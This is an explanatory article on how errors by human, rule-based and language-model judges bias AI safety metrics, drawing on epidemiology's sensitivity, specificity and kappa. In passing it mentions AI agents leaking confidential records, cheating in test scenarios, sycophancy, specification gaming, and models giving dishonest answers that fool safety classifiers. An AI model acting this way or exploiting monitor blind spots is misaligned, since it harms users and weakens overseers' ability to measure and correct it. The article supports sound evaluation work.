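# Misclassified oversight labels and the bias they introduce into AI safety metrics

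## Failure labels and the ways they can be wrong

An AI safety metric is a number that summarises how often an AI system does something harmful or forbidden, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot complies with. Developers use these numbers to decide whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means reporting that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Each score is calculated from failure labels, which record whether a person or program decided that an output was a failure of a given kind. The person or program that assigns these labels in routine use is the judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the metric.

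Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly identify some healthy people as sick. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1940s, and most of the terms below come from their work.

### From event to published number

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. In one example, an AI office assistant at a medical practice stores notes over several months on a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Another diabetic patient then writes to ask about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's records into its reply.

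Before this event can enter a statistic, someone has to find it. In a test, researchers collect the reply to every request on a fixed list. In a live service, the developer might read a small sample of conversations or wait for the patient to complain. A judge then labels the reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a language model as the judge, gave it the incoming message, the material retrieved from memory and the assistant's reply, and told it to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The judge also assigns each unsafe reply to a category, in this case probably a breach of confidentiality. Finally, someone divides the number of labelled failures by a denominator, which matters as much as the count. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran part of their study on inputs that had already caused at least one agent to fail in a pilot, and they warn against reading those rates as the frequency of failure in deployment.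 The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, states its denominator alongside the result. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, as a mean over 25 scenarios.

Several kinds of judge assign failure labels. Human raters remain common where accuracy matters most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used 2,370 outputs labelled by its researchers and 4,272 more labelled by paid outside workers who had passed a ten-question quiz. Rule-based checks cost far less. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings disguised as passwords in an agent's files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in its output or logs. Such a rule is almost never wrong about the string itself, but it would miss a password the agent had written in another encoding. Language models do much of the remaining labelling, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls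 them the de facto standard for evaluation at scale. Editors of incident databases label news reports of AI accidents. Users also act as judges when they report bad answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for an update of two models, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat all of these judges as functions that take a prompt and a response and return 0 or 1. They also define an "oracle", which returns the verdict the criteria call for, as an expert might when ruling on whether a response broke a company's written policy. Researchers want to draw conclusions about the oracle's verdicts, but they have only the judge's.

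Researchers usually replace the oracle with a reference label, a more careful label that they treat as correct when they check a judge. Machine-learning papers often call it the gold label or the human label. Researchers can also get a reference label by planting the failures. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected known faults into records of clinical tasks, then compared a benchmark's own grader, a rule-based checker and language-model judges on the same faults. When nobody planted the failure, the reference label is somebody's opinion, and experts can disagree about it.

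### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 conversations (an invented number), runs its usual judge over all of them, and then obtains a reference label for each one at great expense.

| | Reference label: failure | Reference label: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: failure** | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| **Judge: no failure** | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

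The columns describe the judge. It caught 160 of the 200 true failures, so its sensitivity (Se), also called recall or the true positive rate, is 80%. It cleared 9,310 of the 9,800 conversations without a failure, so its specificity (Sp) is 95% and its false positive rate is 5%. Yerushalmy (1947) used "sensitivity" and "specificity" in these senses in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, to compare X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis.

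The top row shows how far to trust an alarm. The judge flagged 650 conversations, and 160 of them were failures, so its precision is about 25%. Epidemiologists call this the positive predictive value. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends directly on how common failures are. If half of the 10,000 conversations had been failures, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have raised 4,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, for a precision of 94%.

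The true failure rate, the counterpart of a disease's prevalence, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The apparent failure rate, the share the judge labelled as failures, is 650 in 10,000, or 6.5%. A developer without the reference labels would publish 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, even though the judge was right about 94.7% of the conversations. Non-failures outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so the judge's small error rate on non-failures produced more false alarms than there were real failures.

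Youden's J summarizes the judge's performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here is 0.75. It equals the judge's chance of flagging a true failure (80%) minus its chance of flagging anything else (5%). A judge that flags at random scores zero, however often it flags, and a perfect judge scores one. J can be very low even when specificity looks decent. *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors* tests a method that infers people's working conditions from their occupations. For men in highly demanding jobs, the method had a specificity of 0.76 but a sensitivity of only 0.41, so its J was 0.17.

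Most judges can trade false positives against false negatives by flagging more or less readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes such a choice for the classifiers that guard the model against misuse. The company chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false positives.

Papers differ over what counts as a "positive". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats correct answers as positives, so its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The same share is called specificity when failures are the positives. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* uses neither term and reports an error detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

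When failures come in several kinds, the table becomes a confusion matrix, which gives the share of cases in each true category that the judge assigned to every category. A judge can correctly label the leaked patient record "unsafe" but put it in the wrong category. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' instructions for their judge put disclosing personal information to unauthorised parties under confidentiality, and sharing information "outside authorized scope" under authorization. The leak fits either description. Filing it under authorization doesn't change the total number of failures, but it moves one case from confidentiality to authorization.

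### Errors that differ between groups

Most safety claims compare two models, or two versions of one model, so it matters whether the judge errs equally often for both. Misclassification is nondifferential when the error rates are the same in all the groups being compared, and differential when they are not.

In a study comparing breast cancer among women who work nights and women who work days, misclassification is nondifferential if the cancer registry loses one record in ten regardless of working hours. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, notes that women on night shifts may be less likely to go for screening. Doctors would then miss more of their cancers, or find them later, and the misclassification would be differential. Night work could look safer than it is because night workers are screened less often.

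Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared AI agents that have a memory with the same agents without one, and had human annotators check the judge's labels on both. Among replies that the annotators considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 from agents without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 from agents with memory (16.5%). In one false alarm, the agent told a student about the student's own academic record. The judge labelled this a confidentiality breach, while the annotator considered it ordinary work for a university registrar. Agents without memory have no old records to bring up, so the judge presumably has fewer chances to make this mistake with them. The judge and annotators agreed on about 91% of cases overall, but that figure doesn't show the difference in false alarm rates between the two groups.

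Whether misclassification is differential therefore depends on which models are being compared as well as on the judge. The same judge might have equal error rates on two similar chatbots but very different ones on a chatbot and an agent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists this among the reasons why a judge's performance on one model's outputs is weak evidence of how it will perform on another's.

Epidemiologists needed the distinction because their standard tools assumed that labels were correct. The chi-square test, the usual way to test whether two groups differ in how often they have a disease, assumes that every person is in the right cell of the table. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), Irwin Bross examined how the test's conclusions change when some people are in the wrong cell. He noted that doctors miss many cases of some diseases and over-diagnose others because similar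 illnesses look like them. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson reported that errors only make a real difference look smaller, as long as they are equally frequent in both groups and not too large.

That comfort depends on the errors being equal, which epidemiologists had good reason to doubt. Many studies ask sick and healthy people about their past. The sick may search their memories harder because they want an explanation. Doctors also examine some patients more closely than others. Paolo Vineis, in *History of bias* (2002), describes how benign breast disease seemed to multiply the odds of breast cancer by 2.6. But women with the benign condition also had more mammograms, and so more chances of a diagnosis. When researchers compared women who had undergone the same procedures, the association disappeared.

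### Sampling error and selection

Misclassification is easy to confuse with sampling error, the chance error that comes from measuring only a sample of conversations. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. With an apparent failure rate of 6.5%, the usual 95% margin is about half a percentage point either way for 10,000 conversations and about a twentieth of a point for a million. The true rate in the example is 2%, so the larger sample only produces a narrower interval around the wrong number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic errors would remain "even in an infinitely large study". The error bars on most leaderboards cover only sampling error.

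Selection happens before labelling, when a failure never reaches the labeller, so improving the judge does not help. A patient whose records leaked may never learn of it, and most AI accidents are probably never reported to any incident database.

Whether a failure rate involves selection or misclassification depends on its denominator. Suppose a company reads only the conversations that users complain about. If it divides the failures it finds by the number of complaints, it has a selected sample, and the rate describes only complaints. If it divides them by all conversations, it has in effect labelled every conversation without a complaint "no failure", and any failures among those are false negatives. Vineis classes the extra mammograms as an error of information for much the same reason, since women with undetected cancers were still in the study and were counted as healthy.

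Selection can also bias the evaluation of a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sent human labellers only the outputs that a first automated judge had already flagged, because nearly all the others were refusals or irrelevant text and labelling them would have used up the budget. The resulting labels cannot be used to estimate the first judge's sensitivity, because they do not cover the harmful outputs it missed.

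### Agreement is not accuracy

To support their labels, many papers report how often two raters, or a judge and a rater, agree. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa, $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

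Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when failures are rare. In the table above, a judge that labelled every conversation "no failure" would agree with the reference labels 98% of the time without detecting any failures. Its kappa would be 0. However, kappa changes with the failure rate even when a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge in the table has a kappa of about 0.36, but its kappa would be 0.75 if half of the conversations contained failures. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this as a known paradox of kappa.

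Agreement between two raters does not show that either of them is right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters when there is no gold standard. Raters who share a blind spot, or a set of instructions, will agree on their mistakes. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were asked to judge whether a model had gone along with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside workers' assignments and agreed with them on harmful versus harmless in 95% of the samples. That figure is not evidence of how often the models gave instructions that work, which would need different labels to measure.

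## How labelling errors change a single failure rate

The judge in the two-by-two table turned a true failure rate of 2% into an apparent rate of 6.5%. Its sensitivity and specificity are enough to calculate the apparent rate at any other true rate.

### The formula for the apparent rate

Let θ be the true failure rate and p the apparent one. A share θ of the cases are failures, and the judge flags a share Se of them. The other 1 − θ are not failures, and the judge flags a share 1 − Sp of those by mistake. Adding the correct flags to the mistaken ones gives

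$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

For the judge in the table, p is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065.

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − Sp) + Jθ, where J is Youden's J. This is a straight line that runs from the false positive rate at θ = 0 to the sensitivity at θ = 1. With this judge, the apparent failure rate would be 5% for a model that never fails and 80% for one that always fails. Apart from sampling error, no model can score outside that range.

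Missed failures lower the apparent rate and false alarms raise it. The judge misses a share (1 − Se)θ of all cases and raises false alarms on a share (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). Setting the two equal and solving for θ gives the true rate at which they cancel:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1 - Sp}{2 - Se - Sp}$$

The two kinds of error cancel out when the true failure rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this cancelling point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If 750 of 1,000 cases are failures, the judge misses 75 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the other 250, so it still flags 750. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below the cancelling point and too low when it is above. This judge would report 42% at a true rate of 20%, and 84% at a true rate of 90%.

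Lee and colleagues use the same two error rates in an example about accuracy, with correct answers as the positives. Their judge overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. If failures are the positives instead, the same judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and its errors cancel at a failure rate of 25%.

The cancelling point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. A much better judge, with a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 1%, would also break even at 75%, but its bias at every other rate would be a tenth as large. For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, the apparent rate lies somewhere between the true rate and the cancelling point, because

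$$p - \theta^* = J(\theta - \theta^*)$$

So if a published figure is below the cancelling point, the true figure is even lower. A reader who knows roughly how a judge's false positive rate compares with its miss rate can often tell whether the published number is too high or too low. Calculating the size of the error requires running the formula backwards, which brings its own problems.

When false positives and missed failures cancel out, the measured failure rate is correct, but individual labels are still wrong. For the judge in the table, this happens at a true failure rate of 20%. Given 10,000 conversations with 2,000 failures, it would flag 2,000, but 400 of those would be harmless and it would miss 400 real failures. A safety team working through the flagged conversations would waste a fifth of its time on harmless ones.

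The direction of the bias also depends on where the cases come from. Most failures are rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms tend to outnumber missed failures. But developers often build test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, and the true failure rate in these sets can be well above the point where the two kinds of error cancel. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test set of this kind for conversations in which users show signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. Language-model graders flagged disallowed content in about 73% of the replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The addendum doesn't give the graders' error rates, but if they matched those of the judge in the table, the true failure rate would be higher than 73%.

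### Rare failures

Suppose 0.15% of users have a certain kind of dangerous conversation, and a judge detects 90% of these users. Among a million users, 1,500 have such a conversation and the judge detects 1,350. The measured rate also depends on how many of the other 998,500 users the judge wrongly flags.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Apparent rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
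| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 1.13% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 0.235% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 0.145% | 93% |

A judge with 99% specificity labels about 99% of these users correctly, but it overstates the failure rate more than sevenfold, and seven out of every eight users it flags are false alarms. With a specificity of 99.99%, the apparent rate falls slightly below the true one, because the true rate at which missed failures and false alarms cancel has dropped to about 0.1% and the missed failures now outnumber the false alarms.

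Sensitivity has very little effect on the published rate. If the judge with 99% specificity found only half of the dangerous conversations, the apparent rate would fall from 1.13% to 1.07%. This is because sensitivity in the formula applies only to the share θ of conversations that are dangerous, while specificity applies to the remaining 1 − θ. At a true rate of 0.15%, a one-point change in specificity moves the apparent rate about 666 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity.

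This makes the apparent rate a poor guide to how many users the judge misses. In the example, missed users rise from 150 to 750 per million while the apparent rate improves slightly.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The true rate in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress. The labels describe the user, so a positive label does not mean the model failed, but the arithmetic is the same.

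| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users and estimated about 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two categories. Some users appear in more than one category.

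OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can have a significant effect on the reported numbers, and that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods develop. It added in a footnote that precision trades off against recall, so it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a population of one million, a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would find 99 of the 100 sick people and flag 9,999 healthy ones.

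These warnings are sound, but they don't quantify the errors. OpenAI gives no sensitivity, specificity or precision for the system that detected the conversations. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are the raw share flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that any evaluation using a language model as a judge report the judge's estimated error rates and whether the results are corrected. The only agreement figure OpenAI publishes, 71–77% between clinicians, is for the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not the accuracy of the detector.

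If the percentages are raw, a figure of 0.15% implies a specificity of at least 99.85%, because a detector that is better than chance cannot produce a rate below its own false positive rate. Even with specificity that high, the true rate could vary widely. Suppose the detector finds 90% of users with suicidal planning or intent and has a specificity of 99.895%. A true rate of 0.05% would then produce an apparent rate of 0.15%, and 70% of the flagged users would be false alarms. A detector with no false alarms that finds only half of these users would also produce an apparent rate of 0.15%, but from a true rate of 0.30%. Among 800 million users, the true number with suicidal planning or intent would be 400,000 in the first case and 2.4 million in the second.

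The detector's mistakes may also affect OpenAI's estimates of how well the model behaves. The company estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. Calculating such a rate requires choosing which conversations to count in the denominator. If the detector selects them, the rate leaves out the conversations it missed, which may be the ones where distress was hardest for both the detector and ChatGPT to recognise.

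OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, gives no new prevalence estimate and no error rates for detection. It describes short notes that carry safety-related information from one conversation to another, reports improvements on difficult tests, and calls the relevant cases rare. More information may follow in a Community Safety Report, which OpenAI will publish in 2027 according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The first edition will cover the second half of 2026 and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has also published a model card for a different detector, which looks for images of child sexual abuse, with a section on understanding precision in online evaluation.

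Outsiders can look for missed cases by planting cases that should be flagged. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) did this for the alerts ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and received no alerts. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

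The test produced two alerts in 450 prompts, which is evidence that a system of this kind can miss explicit cases. This does not imply a sensitivity of 0.4%, because a single conversation can contain many prompts and not every prompt calls for an alert. The alerts are also a separate feature from the detector behind the 2025 estimates. The false positive rate in real traffic affects a prevalence estimate more than missed cases do, but a test with planted cases cannot measure it. Measuring it requires access to ordinary conversations.

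### Precision on a balanced benchmark

Researchers publish error rates for judges on benchmarks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems with a harmless response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, sycophancy (adopting a wrong answer because the user suggested it) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task). The researchers asked 22 language models to decide whether each of the 3,010 samples contained misbehaviour.

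The benchmark's miss rate is one minus sensitivity, and its false alarm rate is one minus specificity. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. False alarm rates varied about as widely, with GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast among the lowest and two Llama 3.1 models among the highest. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). When Yang and colleagues asked the models to quote evidence for their verdicts, the models missed fewer open safety violations, but false alarms in that category rose sharply.

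All 22 models predate 2026 and most are cheap, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform. The gap between a benchmark and real traffic is a more lasting problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the better models at catching misbehaviour, missed 15% of it and wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless samples. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, about 70% of its flags are correct. If misbehaviour made up 0.15% of cases and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.35% of its flags, or one in 283, would be correct.

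The effect of the failure rate on precision is simplest to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{Se}{1 - Sp} \times \frac{\theta}{1 - \theta}$$

The first fraction on the right describes the judge, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 0.85/0.36, or about 2.4. The second is the ratio of failures to harmless cases, which is 1 on a balanced benchmark and about 1/666 when the true failure rate is 0.15%. A balanced benchmark is a good way to measure both error rates because it supplies plenty of failures and plenty of harmless cases. But the precision measured on it applies only to that mix of cases, so a developer who wants the precision in live use has to recalculate it with the live failure rate.

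The error rates may also change. Many of the harmless samples are deliberately close calls, such as a model resisting a misleading hint or answering a harmful request acceptably. A request for a recipe is much easier to recognise as harmless, so the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic is probably well below 36%. But it would have to fall to about 0.13% for half of the flags to be correct.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct judgements. For harmful questions, Yang and colleagues took pairs of responses from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and labelled the preferred response harmless and the other misbehaviour. The better of two answers can still be harmful, so a judge that flags it may be right. For specification gaming, the researchers accepted a sample as misbehaviour only if two experts agreed. That makes the labels more reliable but removes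 the ambiguous cases, which a judge in live use would also have to label.

Sensitivity also depends on which failures occur. When the researchers trained a small judge model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in programming tasks rose to 86%. A single sensitivity figure for this judge would be an average over the failures in a particular test set. In a service where models seldom write insecure code but often exploit loopholes, the judge would miss most failures.

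### Repeated attempts

Safety tests often give a model many chances to fail. An attacker can rephrase a dangerous request a hundred times and needs only one useful answer, so testers may reasonably count a request as a failure if any of the hundred replies is harmful. The judge then also has a hundred chances to make a mistake. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of N harmless replies is

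$$1 - Sp^N$$

A judge with a false positive rate of 1% on each reply wrongly fails about 10% of harmless cases after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. To keep the false positive rate for whole cases at 1% over 100 attempts, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.99% on each reply.

Sensitivity also rises, partly because of false alarms. A judge that detects 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will count a request that draws one harmful reply in 100 attempts as a failure about 93% of the time. Even when it misses the harmful reply, it will often flag at least one of the 99 harmless ones. Youden's J is 0.79 for single replies but only 0.29 for whole requests. If 5% of requests draw one harmful reply and the rest draw none, the apparent failure rate is about 65%.

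The same thing can happen when a developer counts users instead of messages. A user who sends 100 messages in a week gives the detector 100 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flag were enough to count the user, it would flag about 0.1% of such users by mistake. That is two thirds of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has not explained how it combines messages into a label for a user, so this calculation cannot show how many users OpenAI counted by mistake.

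In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent. A model often gives similar replies to similar requests, and a judge that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the others. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of replies on one tenth of the harmless requests, perhaps those about medication, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts it will have wrongly failed about 10% of the harmless requests instead of 63%. The same average can produce any result from 1%, if the judge always repeats the same mistakes, to 63%, if every mistake is independent. To calculate the bias in a rate based on repeated attempts, the tester therefore needs to know both the average error rate for single replies and how the errors cluster within each request.

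## How labelling errors distort comparisons between models and over time

A judge that reports a 6.5% failure rate when the true rate is 2% may still show which of two models fails more often, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes about both.

### Equal error rates

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B. Each apparent rate is then (1 − Sp) + Jθ, and subtracting one from the other removes the first term:

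$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The apparent difference is J times the true difference. The judge in the two-by-two table had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so its J was 0.75. If the true failure rates are 10% for A and 5% for B, the measured rates are 12.5% and 8.75%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.75, but A still looks worse. The order would reverse only if J were negative, meaning the judge flagged harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones.

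The ratio also shrinks, from 2 to 1.43, because false alarms add between 4 and 5 points to both rates. Missed failures alone would leave the ratio unchanged, since a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and no false alarms would report 8% and 4%. A claim that a new model "halves" the failure rate therefore depends mostly on the judge's specificity, and more so when failures are rare. With true rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the judge in the example would report 5.15% and 5.08%, which would make the twofold difference very hard to notice.

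Smaller differences also take more data to detect. With perfect labels, a developer needs about 430 conversations from each model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 10% and 5%. With this judge, the developer needs about 1,060.

Clinical trials have the same problem when they count "responders", the patients who improve enough to be called a success. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that equal error rates in both arms of a trial shrink the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio, provided the errors are independent of other errors. It found underestimated treatment effects in both of its case studies.

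### When equal errors exaggerate a difference

Epidemiologists summarise this by saying that nondifferential misclassification "biases toward the null", meaning toward no difference. EFSA states the rule for errors in measuring exposure and says it holds "with some exceptions".

Noisy data sometimes give a conservative estimate, as the rule implies, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ* argues that when an association is significant despite nondifferential errors, the true association may be stronger than the observed one. A developer could similarly argue that a poor judge makes a safety improvement look smaller than it is.

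One exception arises with more than two categories. In *Does Nondifferential Misclassification of Exposure Always Bias a True Effect toward the Null Value?*, Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed that equal error rates can then exaggerate the effect at a middle level of exposure or even reverse a trend. According to *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of studies of workers, overestimates are especially likely when the errors move people between non-adjacent categories.

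Failure labels with grades of severity have a similar weakness. Suppose models A and B both produce severe failures 1% of the time, but A produces minor failures 20% of the time and B only 5%. The judge mislabels one in ten minor failures as severe, for both models, and makes no other mistakes. It will report severe failures in 3% of A's outputs and 1.5% of B's. A appears to fail severely twice as often as B, although their true rates are equal, because A produces four times as many minor failures that the judge can mislabel.

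When errors in two labels depend on one another, they can create an apparent difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a company has one language model read 10,000 conversations and record both whether the user is a minor and whether the reply was a failure. In reality, 1,000 of the users are minors and none of the replies is a failure. In 1% of conversations, spread evenly over both age groups, the text is garbled and the model records "minor" and "failure" regardless of the truth. Its false positive rate for failures is 1% in both age groups, so the errors are nondifferential. But all 100 false failures fall among the 1,090 conversations labelled as involving minors, which gives an apparent failure rate of 9.2% for minors and zero for adults.

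Chance can also exaggerate a difference. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) points out that the rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study, while a researcher has the result of one. If a developer tests 400 conversations from each of the models with true rates of 10% and 5%, the measured gap will average 3.75 points but will exceed the true 5 points about 28% of the time. If the true rates are 6% and 5%, the measured gap will exceed the true one about 45% of the time. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* cites a simulation in which overestimates likewise became more likely as the true effect became weaker.

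Selective reporting makes this worse. With 400 conversations per model, a gap in the first example is statistically significant only if it reaches about 4.3 points. The gaps that pass this threshold average about 5.8 points, so a developer who announces only significant improvements will on average overstate them, even when the judge's errors shrink the measured gaps. The fluoride paper's claim is easier to defend, because the paper says only that the association "may" be stronger and covers a whole body of evidence, where chance errors partly cancel in a way they can't in a single comparison of two models.

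The rule can also fail when the comparison is between groups instead of individuals. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows that nondifferential errors in measuring exposure strengthen an association between groups, although they weaken it between individuals. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is 2% in a country where 10% of conversations are about medicine and 4% in a country where 30% are. A program that labels topics with the same error rates as the example judge would put the medical shares at 12.5% and 27.5%. The 2-point rise in the failure rate would then correspond to a 15-point increase in the medical share instead of a 20-point one, so the added risk of medical conversations would look a third larger than it is.

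### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

When the judge's error rates differ between models, the apparent difference between the models can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that both fail half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet its labels give a failure rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

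The sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) behind these figures follow from two equations. When half of the outputs are failures, accuracy is (Se + Sp)/2 and the apparent rate is (Se + 1 − Sp)/2. An accuracy of 0.8 therefore means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.6. For A, the apparent rate of 0.46 means that specificity is 0.08 higher than sensitivity, so sensitivity is 0.76 and specificity is 0.84. For B, the apparent rate of 0.60 means that sensitivity is 0.20 higher than specificity, so sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70.

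| Per 1,000 outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Correct flags | 380 | 450 |
| False alarms | 80 | 150 |
| Apparent failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge flags B's outputs more readily, whether or not they are failures. Accuracy does not reveal this, and neither does J, which is 0.6 for both systems. When J is the same for both, the apparent gap is

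$$p_B - p_A = J(\theta_B - \theta_A) + (f_B - f_A)$$

where f is the false positive rate. In the example the first term is zero and the second is 14 points. This is enough to hide a large real difference. If A failed 73% of the time and B still failed 50%, and the judge kept the same error rates, both would score 60%.

A judge's accuracy only loosely limits the error in a comparison between two systems. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each system could make all of its mistakes by missing failures on one and by flagging successes as failures on the other. If both systems truly fail 50% of the time, their measured failure rates would then be 30% and 70%.

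When failures are rare, the spurious gap between two models' measured failure rates is close to the difference in their false positive rates. At the false positive rates that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found for office assistants with and without memory, two agents that never failed would appear to differ by 12 percentage points.

### Why a judge errs more on one model

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases documented in other papers. In one, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, had a distinctive style of safe response that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified as harmful. They rarely saw such false positives with other models. Current judges probably classify that style more accurately, but a new model may respond in a way that nobody considered when testing the judge.

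Tone can matter as much as content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which opening a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Those judges were choosing between replies rather than labelling failures, but a model that habitually apologises might still get the benefit of the doubt more often than a blunt one.

The evidence on length is less direct. Mazeika and colleagues found that apparent attack success rates fall as the tested model writes longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues consider it plausible that the judge's error rates vary with length. Alternatively, the behaviour itself may differ, for example because a model that starts to comply has more room to change course in a longer output. Separating the two explanations would require reference labels for both short and long outputs.

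Wataoka and colleagues documented that language models acting as judges also tend to favour their own outputs. When a developer uses its own model to judge both its products and its competitors', this preference could carry over to failure labels and make the developer's model look safer than it is, even though the same judge labels every system.

Strange outputs cause false alarms. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge flagged replies containing only the special markers for unknown words or the end of a text, and they filtered these replies out. Mei and colleagues described hallucinated answers that common judges mistake for successful attacks. An attack that confuses a model may produce more such outputs, and so score higher without getting more harmful help from the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some models give dishonest answers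 that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers.

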